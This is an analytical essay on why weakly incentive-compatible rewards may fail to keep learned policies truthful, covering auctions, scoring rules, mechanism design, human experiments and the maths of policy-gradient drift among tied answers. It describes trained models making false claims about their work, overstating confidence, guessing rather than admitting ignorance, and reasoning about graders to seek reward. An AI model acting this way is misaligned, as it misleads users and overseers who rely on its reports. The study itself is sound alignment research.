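# Why weak incentive compatibility may fail when the incentivized agent is a learned policy

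## Truthful incentives, ties and learned policies

In economics, a set of rules is incentive compatible when reporting the truth is a best choice for every participant. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and another at 6. If both bid their true values, the first wins, pays 6 and gains 4, while the second pays and gains nothing. Neither could do better by lying. The winner cannot lower the price, because the other bid sets it. The loser could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for an item they value at 6.

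The loser earns zero with a truthful bid of 6, and would also earn zero with a bid of 0, 3 or 9. Truth is a best choice for this bidder, but it ties with every other bid below 10. A person might bid 6 anyway, out of honesty or in case the rival bids low. But if the bidder is a program trained on rewards, it got the same reward for bidding 3 as for bidding 6, so we can no longer predict its bid from the rules of the auction.

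### The incentive gap

Write U(r; t) for the reward that an agent expects when its private information is t and its report is r. The rules are incentive compatible if

U(t; t) ≥ U(r; t) for every t and every r.

In an auction, U is the value of what the bidder receives minus what the bidder pays. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, adds that truth gives the higher utility only "in the weak sense", since the sign ≥ permits equality. Weak incentive compatibility requires only this inequality. Strict incentive compatibility requires > for every untruthful report, so any lie lowers utility.

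The margin matters as well as the sign. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, measure it as the smallest amount by which truth beats any alternative, taken over all bidders, all true values and all rival bids:

γ = the minimum of U(t; t) − U(r; t) over all t and all r ≠ t.

This is the incentive gap. The loser's bid of 3 is enough to make it zero in the auction above. The definition assumes a finite list of possible reports. With a continuous range of bids, the payoff lost by lying usually shrinks to zero as the lie approaches the truth.

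Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be a best choice whatever the other participants do. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires this only on average over the others' private information, and only when the others report truthfully.

Averaging over a rival's possible bids can remove a tie. Suppose the bidder who values the item at 6 can bid any whole number from 0 to 12, and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Bidding 6 now earns 1.5 on average. Bids of 5 and 7 earn about 1.46, and bids of 3 and 9 earn about 1.13, because lower bids lose some profitable auctions and higher bids win some at a loss. Truthful bidding is strictly best, by at least 1/24. Whether there is a tie therefore depends on the rival bids a bidder faces as well as on the rules. A program whose rival always bids 10 faces the tie in every round, and Kolumbus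 and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, proved that a common type of learning bidder facing a stronger rival need not settle on truthful bidding.

### The same distinction for forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to the meteorological literature and to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A rule is proper if no other statement gives a forecaster a lower expected penalty than the true belief does, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher one. These definitions correspond to weak and strict incentive compatibility, with beliefs in place of valuations and penalties in place of rewards.

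Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7, and compare three rules. The constant rule charges 0.50 whatever happens. The zero–one rule charges 1 if the forecast falls on the wrong side of one half and nothing otherwise. The Brier score charges (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The expected penalties are these:

| Stated probability | Constant | Zero–one | Brier |
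|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 (the true belief) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The constant rule is trivially proper because 0.7 gets the same score as any other forecast. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)² and is smallest only at p = 0.7. The zero–one rule lies between the two. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives it as a prominent example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Our forecaster has a reason to say that rain is more likely than not, but no reason to say 0.7 when 0.51 or 1.0 would get the same penalty.

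A strict incentive to report truthfully can also be small. If forecasters state probabilities in steps of 0.1, a truthful report scores better than the nearest alternatives by 0.01 in expected Brier score. With steps of 0.01, the difference falls to 0.0001.

Sometimes no strict rule exists. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers forecasters who may state a set of probability distributions when they cannot commit to one, and proves that only a constant score is proper for all such forecasts. A forecaster with an exact belief then gets the same score for stating it as for saying that anything is possible.

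At such a tie, the other terms in the payoff determine which report is best. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the expert receives a constant score minus an expected audit cost that grows as the report departs from the truth, so only the honest report maximizes the total. For a human expert, the constant score resembles a salary and the audit is a familiar threat, but the paper says it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

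### What a learned policy is

A policy maps each input to probabilities over possible outputs. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is text. A learned policy is one produced by training. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward, which is a number that scores each output.

A policy-gradient method samples outputs from the model, scores them with the reward function, and updates the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Suppose a model gives answer A on 20% of its attempts and answer B on the rest, and that A earns 1 and B earns 0. The average reward is 0.2, so A scores 0.8 above average and B scores 0.2 below, and the update raises the probability of A. If both answers earned 1, neither would score above average, so the update would not favor either.

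Training selects among behaviours that occur, so the reward an honest answer would have earned has no effect unless the model happens to produce one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process in terms of population genetics. It studies GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Each answer pushes the policy toward itself in proportion to its advantage, meaning its reward relative to the group, so a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how much extra reward it brings. With a single constant fitted on one training run, the resulting equation predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, without any account of what the model wanted or understood. This is good evidence that training works by selection where rewards differ, but predicting reward gains doesn't show which of two equally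 rewarded behaviours will prevail.

Proposals to apply incentive compatibility to AI tend to assume that agents maximize an objective. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) suggest designing rules under which self-interested AI agents produce the outcomes that people want, and assume that the agents will seek to maximize the objectives they acquired in training. Their opening example is a cake that two agents must share: one cuts and the other chooses first. The cutter has a strict incentive to cut fairly, because dividing the cake into 0.4 and 0.6 leaves the cutter with 0.4, while an equal cut yields 0.5. But the paper also relies on the second-price auction, where it describes truthful bidding as weakly dominant. Assuming maximization is enough to predict an equal cut, but it does not determine what the losing bidder bids,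 because every losing bid gives that bidder the highest payoff available.

Some trained models do reason about their rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased during one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, and hypothesizes that such training is the main cause of reward-seeking. A model that reasons this way might work out which report earns the highest reward. If several reports tied for the highest reward, however, this reasoning would not determine which one it chose, so the choice would have to depend on something else.

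### Where ties come from

Some ties arise because the report does not affect the outcome. With the rival at 10, the losing bidder gets the same payoff from bidding 3 or 6, because the winner and the price are the same. A forecaster under a constant score also gets the same score whatever it reports. Such ties may hold in some situations and not in others, as the example of the randomly bidding rival showed, and a policy that rarely encounters situations where its report matters gets little training on them.

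Other ties arise because the reward ignores part of the output. Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a confident correct answer and a lucky guess therefore get the same reward. If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.7 whether it claims to be 70% sure or 99% sure. They propose subtracting a Brier penalty on the stated confidence q, which makes the expected reward 0.49 − (q − 0.7)². Honestly stating 70% then gives an expected reward of 0.49, while claiming 99% gives about 0.41.

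A right-or-wrong reward can produce dishonesty through strict incentives as well as ties. Declining to answer and answering wrongly both earn 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.05 more on average than admitting ignorance. Training therefore pushes the policy toward guessing. Stated confidence is tied because the reward is the same whatever confidence the policy reports, so the reward doesn't push it in any direction.

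Ties can also arise when several strategies or conventions earn the same reward. For example, suppose a sender sees a red or a blue card, a receiver must name its colour, and both are rewarded when the receiver is right. They can succeed every time if the sender says "red" for red and "blue" for blue, or if both have learned the swapped code. A sender who switched codes alone would lose reward, so the incentive gap may well be positive with the receiver's behaviour held fixed, even though the two conventions are tied. Mechanism designers usually accept such ties. Nisan notes that the standard definition of a successful mechanism requires only that some equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone, gives the desired outcome, and that it allows other equilibria to exist. A designer can accept the other equilibria when people are expected to play the truthful one,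 but a learning process might arrive at any of them.

### Three claims to test

Whether weak incentive compatibility fails for learned policies depends on three claims, and each could turn out false while the others hold.

When truth and lying earn the same reward, training does not push the policy toward truth. This follows almost directly from the policy gradient, which acts on differences in reward, but it holds only if the tie is exact in the situations that training samples. Random rivals, a small penalty on length or a grader that slightly prefers candid answers would all break the tie, some of them in favour of honesty. A rule that is weakly incentive compatible on paper may therefore be strictly incentive compatible in practice, or may slightly favour lying.

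Another is that something other than the intended incentive then decides what the policy does. An Alignment Forum essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argues that many different motivations would earn a model the maximum reward, so predicting the result also requires what it calls implicit priors, meaning the habits left by pretraining on text and possible tendencies of training to favour simple or fast computations. The essay offers these as considerations and does not measure them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates another influence in a small simulation. GRPO trained a policy over a finite table of actions, using a reward that depended on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that played no part in the reward but could correlate with quality. With the reward function unchanged, the trait became more common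 when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it could not spread. This means that training can make a model sound more confident without ever scoring its wording, if confident wording tends to accompany correct answers in the model's samples.

The remaining claim is that whatever breaks a tie need not favour truth, which is weaker than predicting that trained models will lie at ties. A model that starts out truthful may stay truthful, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows that the motivations developers intend may have a head start, because developers make them salient to the model. Honesty would then depend on the starting point, and a different one could lead to a different report under the same reward. Experiments can check this by holding the reward fixed and varying the initial model, the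 optimizer or the other players. If truthful reporting survived all these changes, the worry about ties would be much weaker.

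## How economists treat ties, and what people do at them

In mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants, economists usually settle for weak incentive compatibility, partly because strict incentives are hard to provide. In the second-price auction, for example, every losing bid earns its bidder zero. The weak version also seems to deliver most of the benefits. Artemov, Che and He (2022) note in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* that it leaves less scope for mistakes, which levels the playing field, and makes people's choices easier for researchers to interpret. These benefits depend on people telling the truth even when they would do just as well by lying.

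Theorists usually assume that an agent who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the designer prefers. This convention suits the usual standard of success, which Kartik and Tercieux call partial implementation. Partial implementation requires only one good equilibrium, whereas full implementation requires every equilibrium to be good.

### A bonus that leaves the worker indifferent

Problems in which an employer must motivate a worker show the convention at work. Suppose the employer cannot observe effort, only whether a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker 2 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the employer pays a bonus b for success, effort is a best choice when

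0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 5.

The standard solution is a bonus of exactly 5. The worker then expects to gain 2 with or without effort, and economists assume that the worker makes the effort. Without that assumption, there is no cheapest contract that works, because for any bonus above 5, a smaller one still above 5 would also work.

Economists accept the convention because a tiny payment can often replace it. A bonus of 5.01 makes effort strictly better by 0.004 and costs the employer an extra 0.008 on average. The bonus works because success is evidence of effort. An auctioneer has no such evidence of a bidder's valuation, so a small payment for bidding 6 would also give people with other valuations a reason to bid 6.

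### Agents who are honest when it costs them nothing

Some theorists justify the convention by assuming a mild taste for honesty. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call an agent partially honest if the agent strictly prefers a truthful message whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good as the lie would. Such an agent tells the truth when the outcomes are equally good but would still lie for any gain, however small.

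Their planner wants to choose an outcome that suits the state of the world, which the participants know and the planner does not. Every Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium defined earlier, must lead to a suitable outcome. The economist Eric Maskin showed that, with purely self-interested participants, this is possible only if the planner's goal is monotonic, meaning that if an outcome suits one state but not another, some participant must change how they rank it against an alternative. If participants could have any preferences, the only rules that choose a single outcome for each state and satisfy this condition are those that always choose the same outcome.

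Dutta and Sen prove that monotonicity is unnecessary when there are three or more participants and one is partially honest. Their result still assumes a weak condition called no veto power, which requires the planner to count an outcome as suitable if all but one of the participants like it best. Their mechanism asks each participant to announce a state, an outcome and a whole number. If everyone, or everyone but one, announces the same state and the same outcome suited to it, the planner chooses that outcome. Otherwise, the participant with the highest number chooses the outcome.

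Suppose all participants announce the same false state. Nobody can change the outcome alone, so self-interested participants are tied between lying and telling the truth, and the shared lie is an equilibrium. A partially honest participant would switch to the truth, because the outcome stays the same and honesty is the only difference, so the shared lie is no longer an equilibrium. Where participants disagree more widely, almost any of them could take control by naming a higher number. This is stable only if all but one already have their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition makes that outcome acceptable.

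The planner doesn't need to know who the honest participant is. In a version with uncertainty, it is enough that one particular participant has some positive probability, however low, of being partially honest. If everyone is partially honest and preferences satisfy a further condition, which ordinary exchange economies meet, the planner can make telling the truth strictly dominant. Two-person problems are harder, and some goals cannot be achieved even when both people are partially honest. The assumption is powerful because the mechanism is designed to create ties, so even a preference too weak to outweigh any material gain can decide the outcome.

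### Harmless lies that combine into a bad outcome

*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) makes no assumption about honesty and looks for rules under which truth is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose the bidder who values the item at 10 bids 3, and the bidder who values it at 6 bids 12. The second bidder wins, pays 3 and gains 3. Each lie is tied with the truth, because the first bidder would still lose with a bid of 10, and the second would still win at a price of 3 with a bid of 6. The lies therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

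The paper's *rectangular property* rules out such combinations. If no participant would gain or lose by switching from a false report to the truth while the others' reports stay fixed, the property requires the outcome to be the same as if everyone had been truthful. A rule is securely implementable exactly when truth is a dominant strategy and this property holds. Secure implementation does not require strict incentives. In one of the paper's examples, people divide a cake and pay one another, and a person who receives no cake may be able to misreport slightly. That tie is harmless because the misreport doesn't change anyone's cake or money.

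Many familiar rules fail, however. Under majority voting over a single number, such as a tax rate, the median voter's choice wins. If everyone wants 30% but reports 20%, no single voter can move the median, so the false result is stable. Saijo and colleagues prove that without side payments, any secure single-outcome rule in this setting lets one person control the result. For a yes-or-no public project with payments allowed, no secure rule always picks the option with the greatest total benefit.

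### What people did in the laboratory

Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, describes second-price auction experiments by John Kagel and co-authors in which people rarely bid their true values and usually bid too much. Overbidding ties with truthful bidding only for some rival bids. Someone who values an item at 6 and bids 9 does as well as by bidding 6 if the highest rival bid is 3 or 10, but if it is 8, they pay 8 for something worth 6 to them. The experiments therefore show that people can miss a dominant strategy, but not that indifference is the cause.

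An experiment by Timothy Cason and co-authors, including Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, bears more directly on ties. Saijo and Yamato (2007) give the details in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), an article in Japanese. The experiment compared two mechanisms in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. The pivotal mechanism approves a project if the reported net benefits add up to zero or more, and taxes anyone whose report changes the decision. The other mechanism, the only secure one of the two, chooses the average of two people's reported ideal levels of a public good, with payments that make misreporting costly.

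Each mechanism had two sessions of 20 people, one in Tokyo and one at Purdue University in the United States. Participants had a new partner in each of 8 or 10 rounds, which gave 180 pairs of choices per mechanism. They saw a table of payoffs, but not the rules, and chose a number from 1 to 25.

In the pivotal mechanism, 327 of the 625 possible pairs of choices were Nash equilibria, and 165 of these led to the project being wrongly rejected. Both participants chose a dominant strategy in 90 of the 180 observed pairs, or 50%. Another 61 pairs played other equilibria, but only one of these pairs rejected the project. The remaining 29 pairs were not in equilibrium, and all of them rejected it. In the secure mechanism, both participants chose the dominant strategy in 146 pairs, or 81%.

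Truth was not strictly dominant in either mechanism. The secure version used whole numbers and rounded payoffs, so truth could tie with the numbers next to it, but any number further away earned strictly less. The two mechanisms therefore differed both in how many equilibria they had and in how often a player could depart from truth without earning less. The comparison supports the view that ties make truthful play less common, but it does not show which difference mattered more.

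The experiment's designers had renumbered the options, so participants had no reason to see one number as a truthful report and another as a lie. In half the pairs, both people still chose dominant strategies, compared with fewer than 1% if they had chosen at random. People can therefore arrive at truthful play by comparing payoffs, without any wish to be honest, at least when a table shows them what every choice would earn.

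### College applicants who leave places off their lists

Many countries assign college places by deferred acceptance. Applicants submit ranked lists, and each course provisionally keeps the highest-scoring applicants it has room for. Rejected applicants move to the next course on their lists until everyone either has a place or has run out of courses. Ranking courses truthfully is always at least as good for an applicant as submitting any other list, but leaving out a course that would have rejected them anyway doesn't change their own place.

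Researchers usually can't see what applicants want, so they look for choices that are hard to explain as preferences. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, used 2007 admissions data from the Australian state of Victoria, where many courses came in two versions that differed only in price. The full-fee version cost about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, and the reduced-fee version typically cost about 7,000. The study counted applicants who listed the full-fee version of a course but not the reduced-fee one. It included only people with space left on their 12-course lists, who could have added the cheaper version without dropping another choice.

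Of the 2,915 applicants who could have made this mistake, 1,009 did. Only 14 to 201 of them would have received a different place by adding the cheaper course. The range is wide because it depends on where they would have ranked it. Studies of admissions in Hungary and Israel, which looked at scholarships instead of fees, found a similar pattern, as Artemov and colleagues report:

| Admissions system | Applicants who could make the mistake | Applicants who made it | Share of them whose result it changed |
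|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, colleges | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 4–9% |
| Australia, colleges | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 1–20% |
| Israel, graduate programmes | 672 | 130 (19%) | 2–8% |

In Victoria, applicants with lower admission scores were more likely to leave out the cheaper course, even when Artemov and colleagues controlled for a separate measure of academic ability. This fits the idea that people omit places they don't expect to get. Applicants with lower ability also made more omissions, so misunderstanding may have played a part. As applicants revised their lists over time, the number with omissions rose, while the number whose omissions left them worse off fell. This is the clearest evidence that people correct harmful mistakes but leave harmless ones alone.

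People still make some costly mistakes. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that mistakes in Hungary were more common when their expected cost was lower, but in 2013 they still cost an average of 114 to 365 dollars each. Even when each applicant has only a small chance of losing a scholarship, the losses add up across thousands of applicants.

Leaving a college off the list can affect other applicants even when it doesn't change the applicant's own placement. Artemov and colleagues give an example with three applicants and three colleges that have one place each. The third applicant will get college C whether they list all three colleges or only C. If they list all three, their applications set off a chain of rejections that leaves the other two applicants with their second choices. If they list only C, the other two get their first choices, although the third applicant had a stronger claim to each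 of those places than the person who received it.

This problem mostly disappears in large markets. The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, the assignment of places comes arbitrarily close to the one that truthful lists would produce, even if almost all applicants submit untruthful lists. One condition is that every type of applicant is truthful with at least some small probability. Other conditions concern the variety of applicants, and together they make it unlikely that one person's list sets off a long chain of rejections.

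The assignment may be right even when the lists are unreliable evidence of what people want. In simulations of a policy change, the researchers mispredicted up to 40% of new assignments when they assumed that applicants would keep the same lists. The error fell to 4.5% when they inferred preferences only from the courses each applicant could have entered. Lies that don't hurt the applicant may therefore be acceptable if the goal is a good allocation of places, but they are a problem for anyone who needs to believe the reports.

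### Why human ties often favour truth

Many people dislike lying even when it pays. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives more money for a higher number. Nobody can check the report, so a person who cared only about money would always claim the best-paid number. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

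If people resist lies that pay, a much weaker aversion to lying should be enough to make them tell the truth at a tie. Kartik and Tercieux note that the strength of the aversion may vary between people. This variation matters less for Dutta and Sen's theorem, which needs only one partially honest participant. The college applicants do not necessarily contradict this evidence, because leaving an unlikely course off a list may not feel like lying in the way that reporting a six after rolling a two does.

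### What carries over to a learned policy

Policy-gradient training should produce a similar difference between lies that reduce reward and lies that don't, because it acts only on differences in reward. Individually harmless lies can also combine into a bad outcome, so the bad equilibria of the second-price auction are a concern for algorithmic bidders as well as for people.

A learned policy prefers honesty at a tie only if its training or data gave it that preference. Human writing may pass on some of it, and developers can add an honesty term to the reward, but a reward that scores only the outcome will not create it. Having several participants may also help less with learned policies than with people. Among three people, there is a fair chance that at least one is partially honest, but three copies of the same trained model are likely to share the same habit, whether honest or not.

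Small extra payments are also less dependable when the agent learns by trial. A worker who can calculate both expected payoffs will prefer effort because the 5.01 bonus makes it worth 0.004 more. An algorithm that learned those payoffs only by trial would need more than 600,000 attempts at each action before that difference was as large as one standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise.

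## What gradient training does when several answers earn the same reward

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question and a checker looks only at the final number. Answer A gives the right number and truthfully says the model worked it out once. Answer B gives the right number but falsely says the model checked it twice. Answer C gives a wrong number. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. Before training, the model gives A with probability 0.4, and B and C with probability 0.3 each.

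Any policy that never gives C earns the maximum reward, whether it always gives A, always gives B or mixes the two. Training will therefore make C rarer, but the reward doesn't determine how much of C's lost probability goes to A and how much to B. The split depends on the training method and the model's initial policy.

If we swap the labels, so that A contains the false claim and B is honest, the rewards, the starting probabilities and every number in the calculations below stay the same. So if training favours A when A is honest, it also favours A when A contains the false claim.

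### Why the likelier answer gains

Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of A, B and C. A softmax policy stores a score z for each answer and makes each probability proportional to e raised to that score. Ordinary policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, r̄, which here equals p₁ + p₂. Differentiating the average reward gives

dz₁/dt = p₁(1 − r̄) and dz₂/dt = p₂(1 − r̄),

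where t is training time, meaning the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The factor 1 − r̄ is the advantage, and it is the same for both answers because they earn the same reward. The factors p₁ and p₂ differ, because the model samples A more often than B and so reinforces it more often. In a softmax policy, log(p₁/p₂) equals z₁ − z₂, so

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄).

At the start this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the ratio of A to B grows even though the two answers earn the same reward. This is drift, meaning movement among tied strategies that is not caused by a difference in reward. The drift is systematic because it comes from the update rule and would occur even with unlimited samples. If A and B began with equal probabilities, the right-hand side would be zero, but any small imbalance would then grow.

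These equations have an exact solution, because training leaves the difference between e^(−z₂) and e^(−z₁) constant. It gives the following path:

| Training time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.33 |
| 26 | 0.649 | 0.324 | 0.027 | 2 |
| 112 | 0.746 | 0.249 | 0.006 | 3 |
| 2,190 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0003 | 10 |
| 240,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000002 | 100 |

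B's probability rises slightly at first, while C's is falling quickly, and then declines. By the time the model gives a wrong number only 0.6% of the time, A's share of the right answers has risen from 57% to 75%. With the labels swapped, A is the answer that contains the false claim, so by that point 75% of the right answers contain it.

### How fast the gap grows

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general form of this equation and conclude that training inevitably collapses onto a single outcome. They argue that the leading outcome's update grows with its probability, so the ratio of its probability to that of every other outcome increases exponentially, even when rewards are equal.

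The equation is right, and A does eventually take all the probability in the three-answer example, but the growth isn't exponential. The argument for exponential growth depends on a constant advantage. Under an exact tie, the advantage equals p₃, the probability of the wrong answer, which training drives to zero. Once A dominates, p₃ shrinks at a rate of about 2p₃², so it is roughly 1/(2t). The log-ratio then grows at a rate of about 1/(2t), so the ratio grows like the square root of t. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore takes about a hundred times as long as the one before, as the last rows of the table show.

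The difference matters because training runs are finite. Exponential growth would remove the less likely answer soon after training began. With square-root growth, a run could end with both answers still common, and the final mixture would depend on when the developers stopped training.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm, or on penalties that keep the policy varied or close to its starting point. This claim is too strong, because such penalties add terms to the equation for the log-ratio, and some algorithms follow a different equation.

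GRPO speeds up the drift because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group of sampled answers. When C has a probability of 1%, a right answer's advantage is 0.01 before this division and, with very large groups, about 0.10 after it. Under GRPO, the ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows roughly in proportion to time rather than to the square root of time.

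Real groups are small, which limits how much training changes the ratio of A to B. In a group of eight answers with four As, three Bs and one C, the average reward is 0.875. Each right answer (A or B) has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one (C) has −2.65. The four As together raise A's score by more than the three Bs raise B's. But if all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. When C's probability has fallen to 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a C, so more than 90% of groups have no effect on the ratio.

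Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find that under GRPO the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, multiplied by the advantage and the number of samples. They tested this on a softmax policy with a small set of outputs, three of them correct, so that they could observe every probability exactly. Training collapsed onto the correct output that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started equally likely, training still collapsed onto one correct output, but which one varied arbitrarily.

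Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker often makes a language model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, which suggests that it has lost some of its correct methods. Research on this loss is about diversity rather than honesty. The same mathematics applies if equally rewarded answers differ in honesty, but evidence that a model loses alternative proofs is not direct evidence that it loses truthful statements.

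### Methods that preserve or equalize the starting ratio

Natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how much it changes the policy's probabilities, and not only for how much it changes the scores. For a softmax policy, this removes the extra factor of p₁ or p₂ from the update, which becomes

dz₁/dt = 1 − r̄ and dz₂/dt = 1 − r̄.

Both scores rise at the same rate, so the ratio of A to B stays at 4 to 3. C's probability falls much faster than under ordinary policy gradient, reaching 0.3% by time 5. The policy approaches 4/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 0 for C. Natural policy gradient therefore preserves any preference for honesty the model already had among its right answers, but doesn't strengthen it or create one.

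*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses equations of this type to compare three ways of training language models. It finds that GRPO leaves the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers unchanged, apart from sampling noise. STaR, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, favours the correct answers that were already more likely. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the correct answers towards equal probabilities.

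The equation for STaR does produce exponential growth. The log-ratio of A to B increases at a rate of (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁ + p₂), which doesn't shrink as C disappears. Starting from 4 to 3, the ratio reaches 10 at time 4.6, 100 at time 7.1 and 1,000 at time 9.4. So the three methods can start from the same model and the same correct answers, and finish with A at nearly 100%, at 57% or at 50%.

The result for GRPO appears to contradict Lochab and colleagues, who find that the more likely answer gains probability, but the two papers make different assumptions about how a reward signal changes the policy. Lochab and colleagues apply it to the scores, as ordinary policy gradient does, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply it in the manner of a natural gradient. A language model fits neither description exactly, because it has no separate score for each complete answer, and an update that favours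 one answer also changes the probabilities of others that share its wording or reasoning. The experiment by Lochab and colleagues confirms their equation for a policy with separate scores, but it doesn't show which equation better describes a large network.

### Random drift

The equations so far describe average changes, but actual training uses samples. To isolate the effect of sampling, remove C and leave only A and B, both with reward 1. Let p be the probability of A and η the step size, and suppose that the algorithm multiplies each update by the raw reward. When the model samples A, the log-odds of A against B change by +2η(1 − p). When it samples B, they change by −2ηp. The average change is

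p × 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ηp = 0.

The policy has no tendency to move in either direction, but it moves at every step. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, each sample shifts the log-odds up or down by 0.1. After 100 samples, the log-odds have typically moved by close to 1, which takes A's probability from 50% to about 73% or 27%, and later updates have no tendency to reverse the change. Movement slows near the extremes. If A has a probability of 99%, each A raises the log-odds by only 0.002, while a B lowers them by 0.198 but occurs on average once in a hundred samples. A policy that gets close to pure honesty or pure dishonesty therefore tends to stay there for a long time.

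Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. When every answer earns 1, an exact baseline is also 1, and the policy stops moving. A baseline of 0.9 would instead leave steps a tenth as large as with no baseline, so random drift at a complete tie depends on errors in the baseline. GRPO avoids these errors because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline, which is exactly 1 when every answer in the group earns 1.

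With C back in the example, GRPO does produce random drift, because groups often contain both right and wrong answers. In a group of eight drawn from the starting policy, A appears on average 0.8 more times than B. The standard deviation of that difference is about 2.3, so B outnumbers A in many groups. If the probabilities stayed the same, the systematic drift towards A would take about nine groups to match the accumulated noise. Before then, the less likely answer could get ahead, and the systematic drift would start to favour it. An honest answer could therefore lose despite a slight initial lead, or win despite a slight initial deficit.

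Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, like *Rate or Fate?* (2026), compare this noise to genetic drift, in which one version of a gene spreads through a small population by chance. *Rate or Fate?* finds that the typical fluctuation is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size would halve it. In the simplest model of genetic drift, a version's chance of eventually taking over equals its initial share of the population. If the same held for the right answers here, A would have a 57% chance of taking over and B a 43% chance.

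Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that GRPO will drift until one answer, or a few, take over completely. Their equation doesn't reduce the sampling noise even when every answer is correct, but GRPO makes no update from a group of samples that are all correct. When a model trains on a single question with two correct answers that earn exactly the same reward, the noise should therefore shrink as wrong answers become rarer, and the drift may stop before either answer takes over. In a real model, training on other questions could keep the drift going, because all the questions share the same weights.

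Proofs that policy gradient converges may not cover cases where several answers earn the same reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) studies the sampled version of softmax policy gradient and assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

### What a KL penalty does

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model that training started from. The standard penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then maximizes the average reward minus this penalty. For any β above zero there is exactly one best policy, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

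reference probability × e^(reward/β).

A and B earn the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same number and their ratio stays at 4 to 3. Changing β only affects how much probability remains on C:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.370 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.405 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.570 | 0.427 | 0.003 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 |

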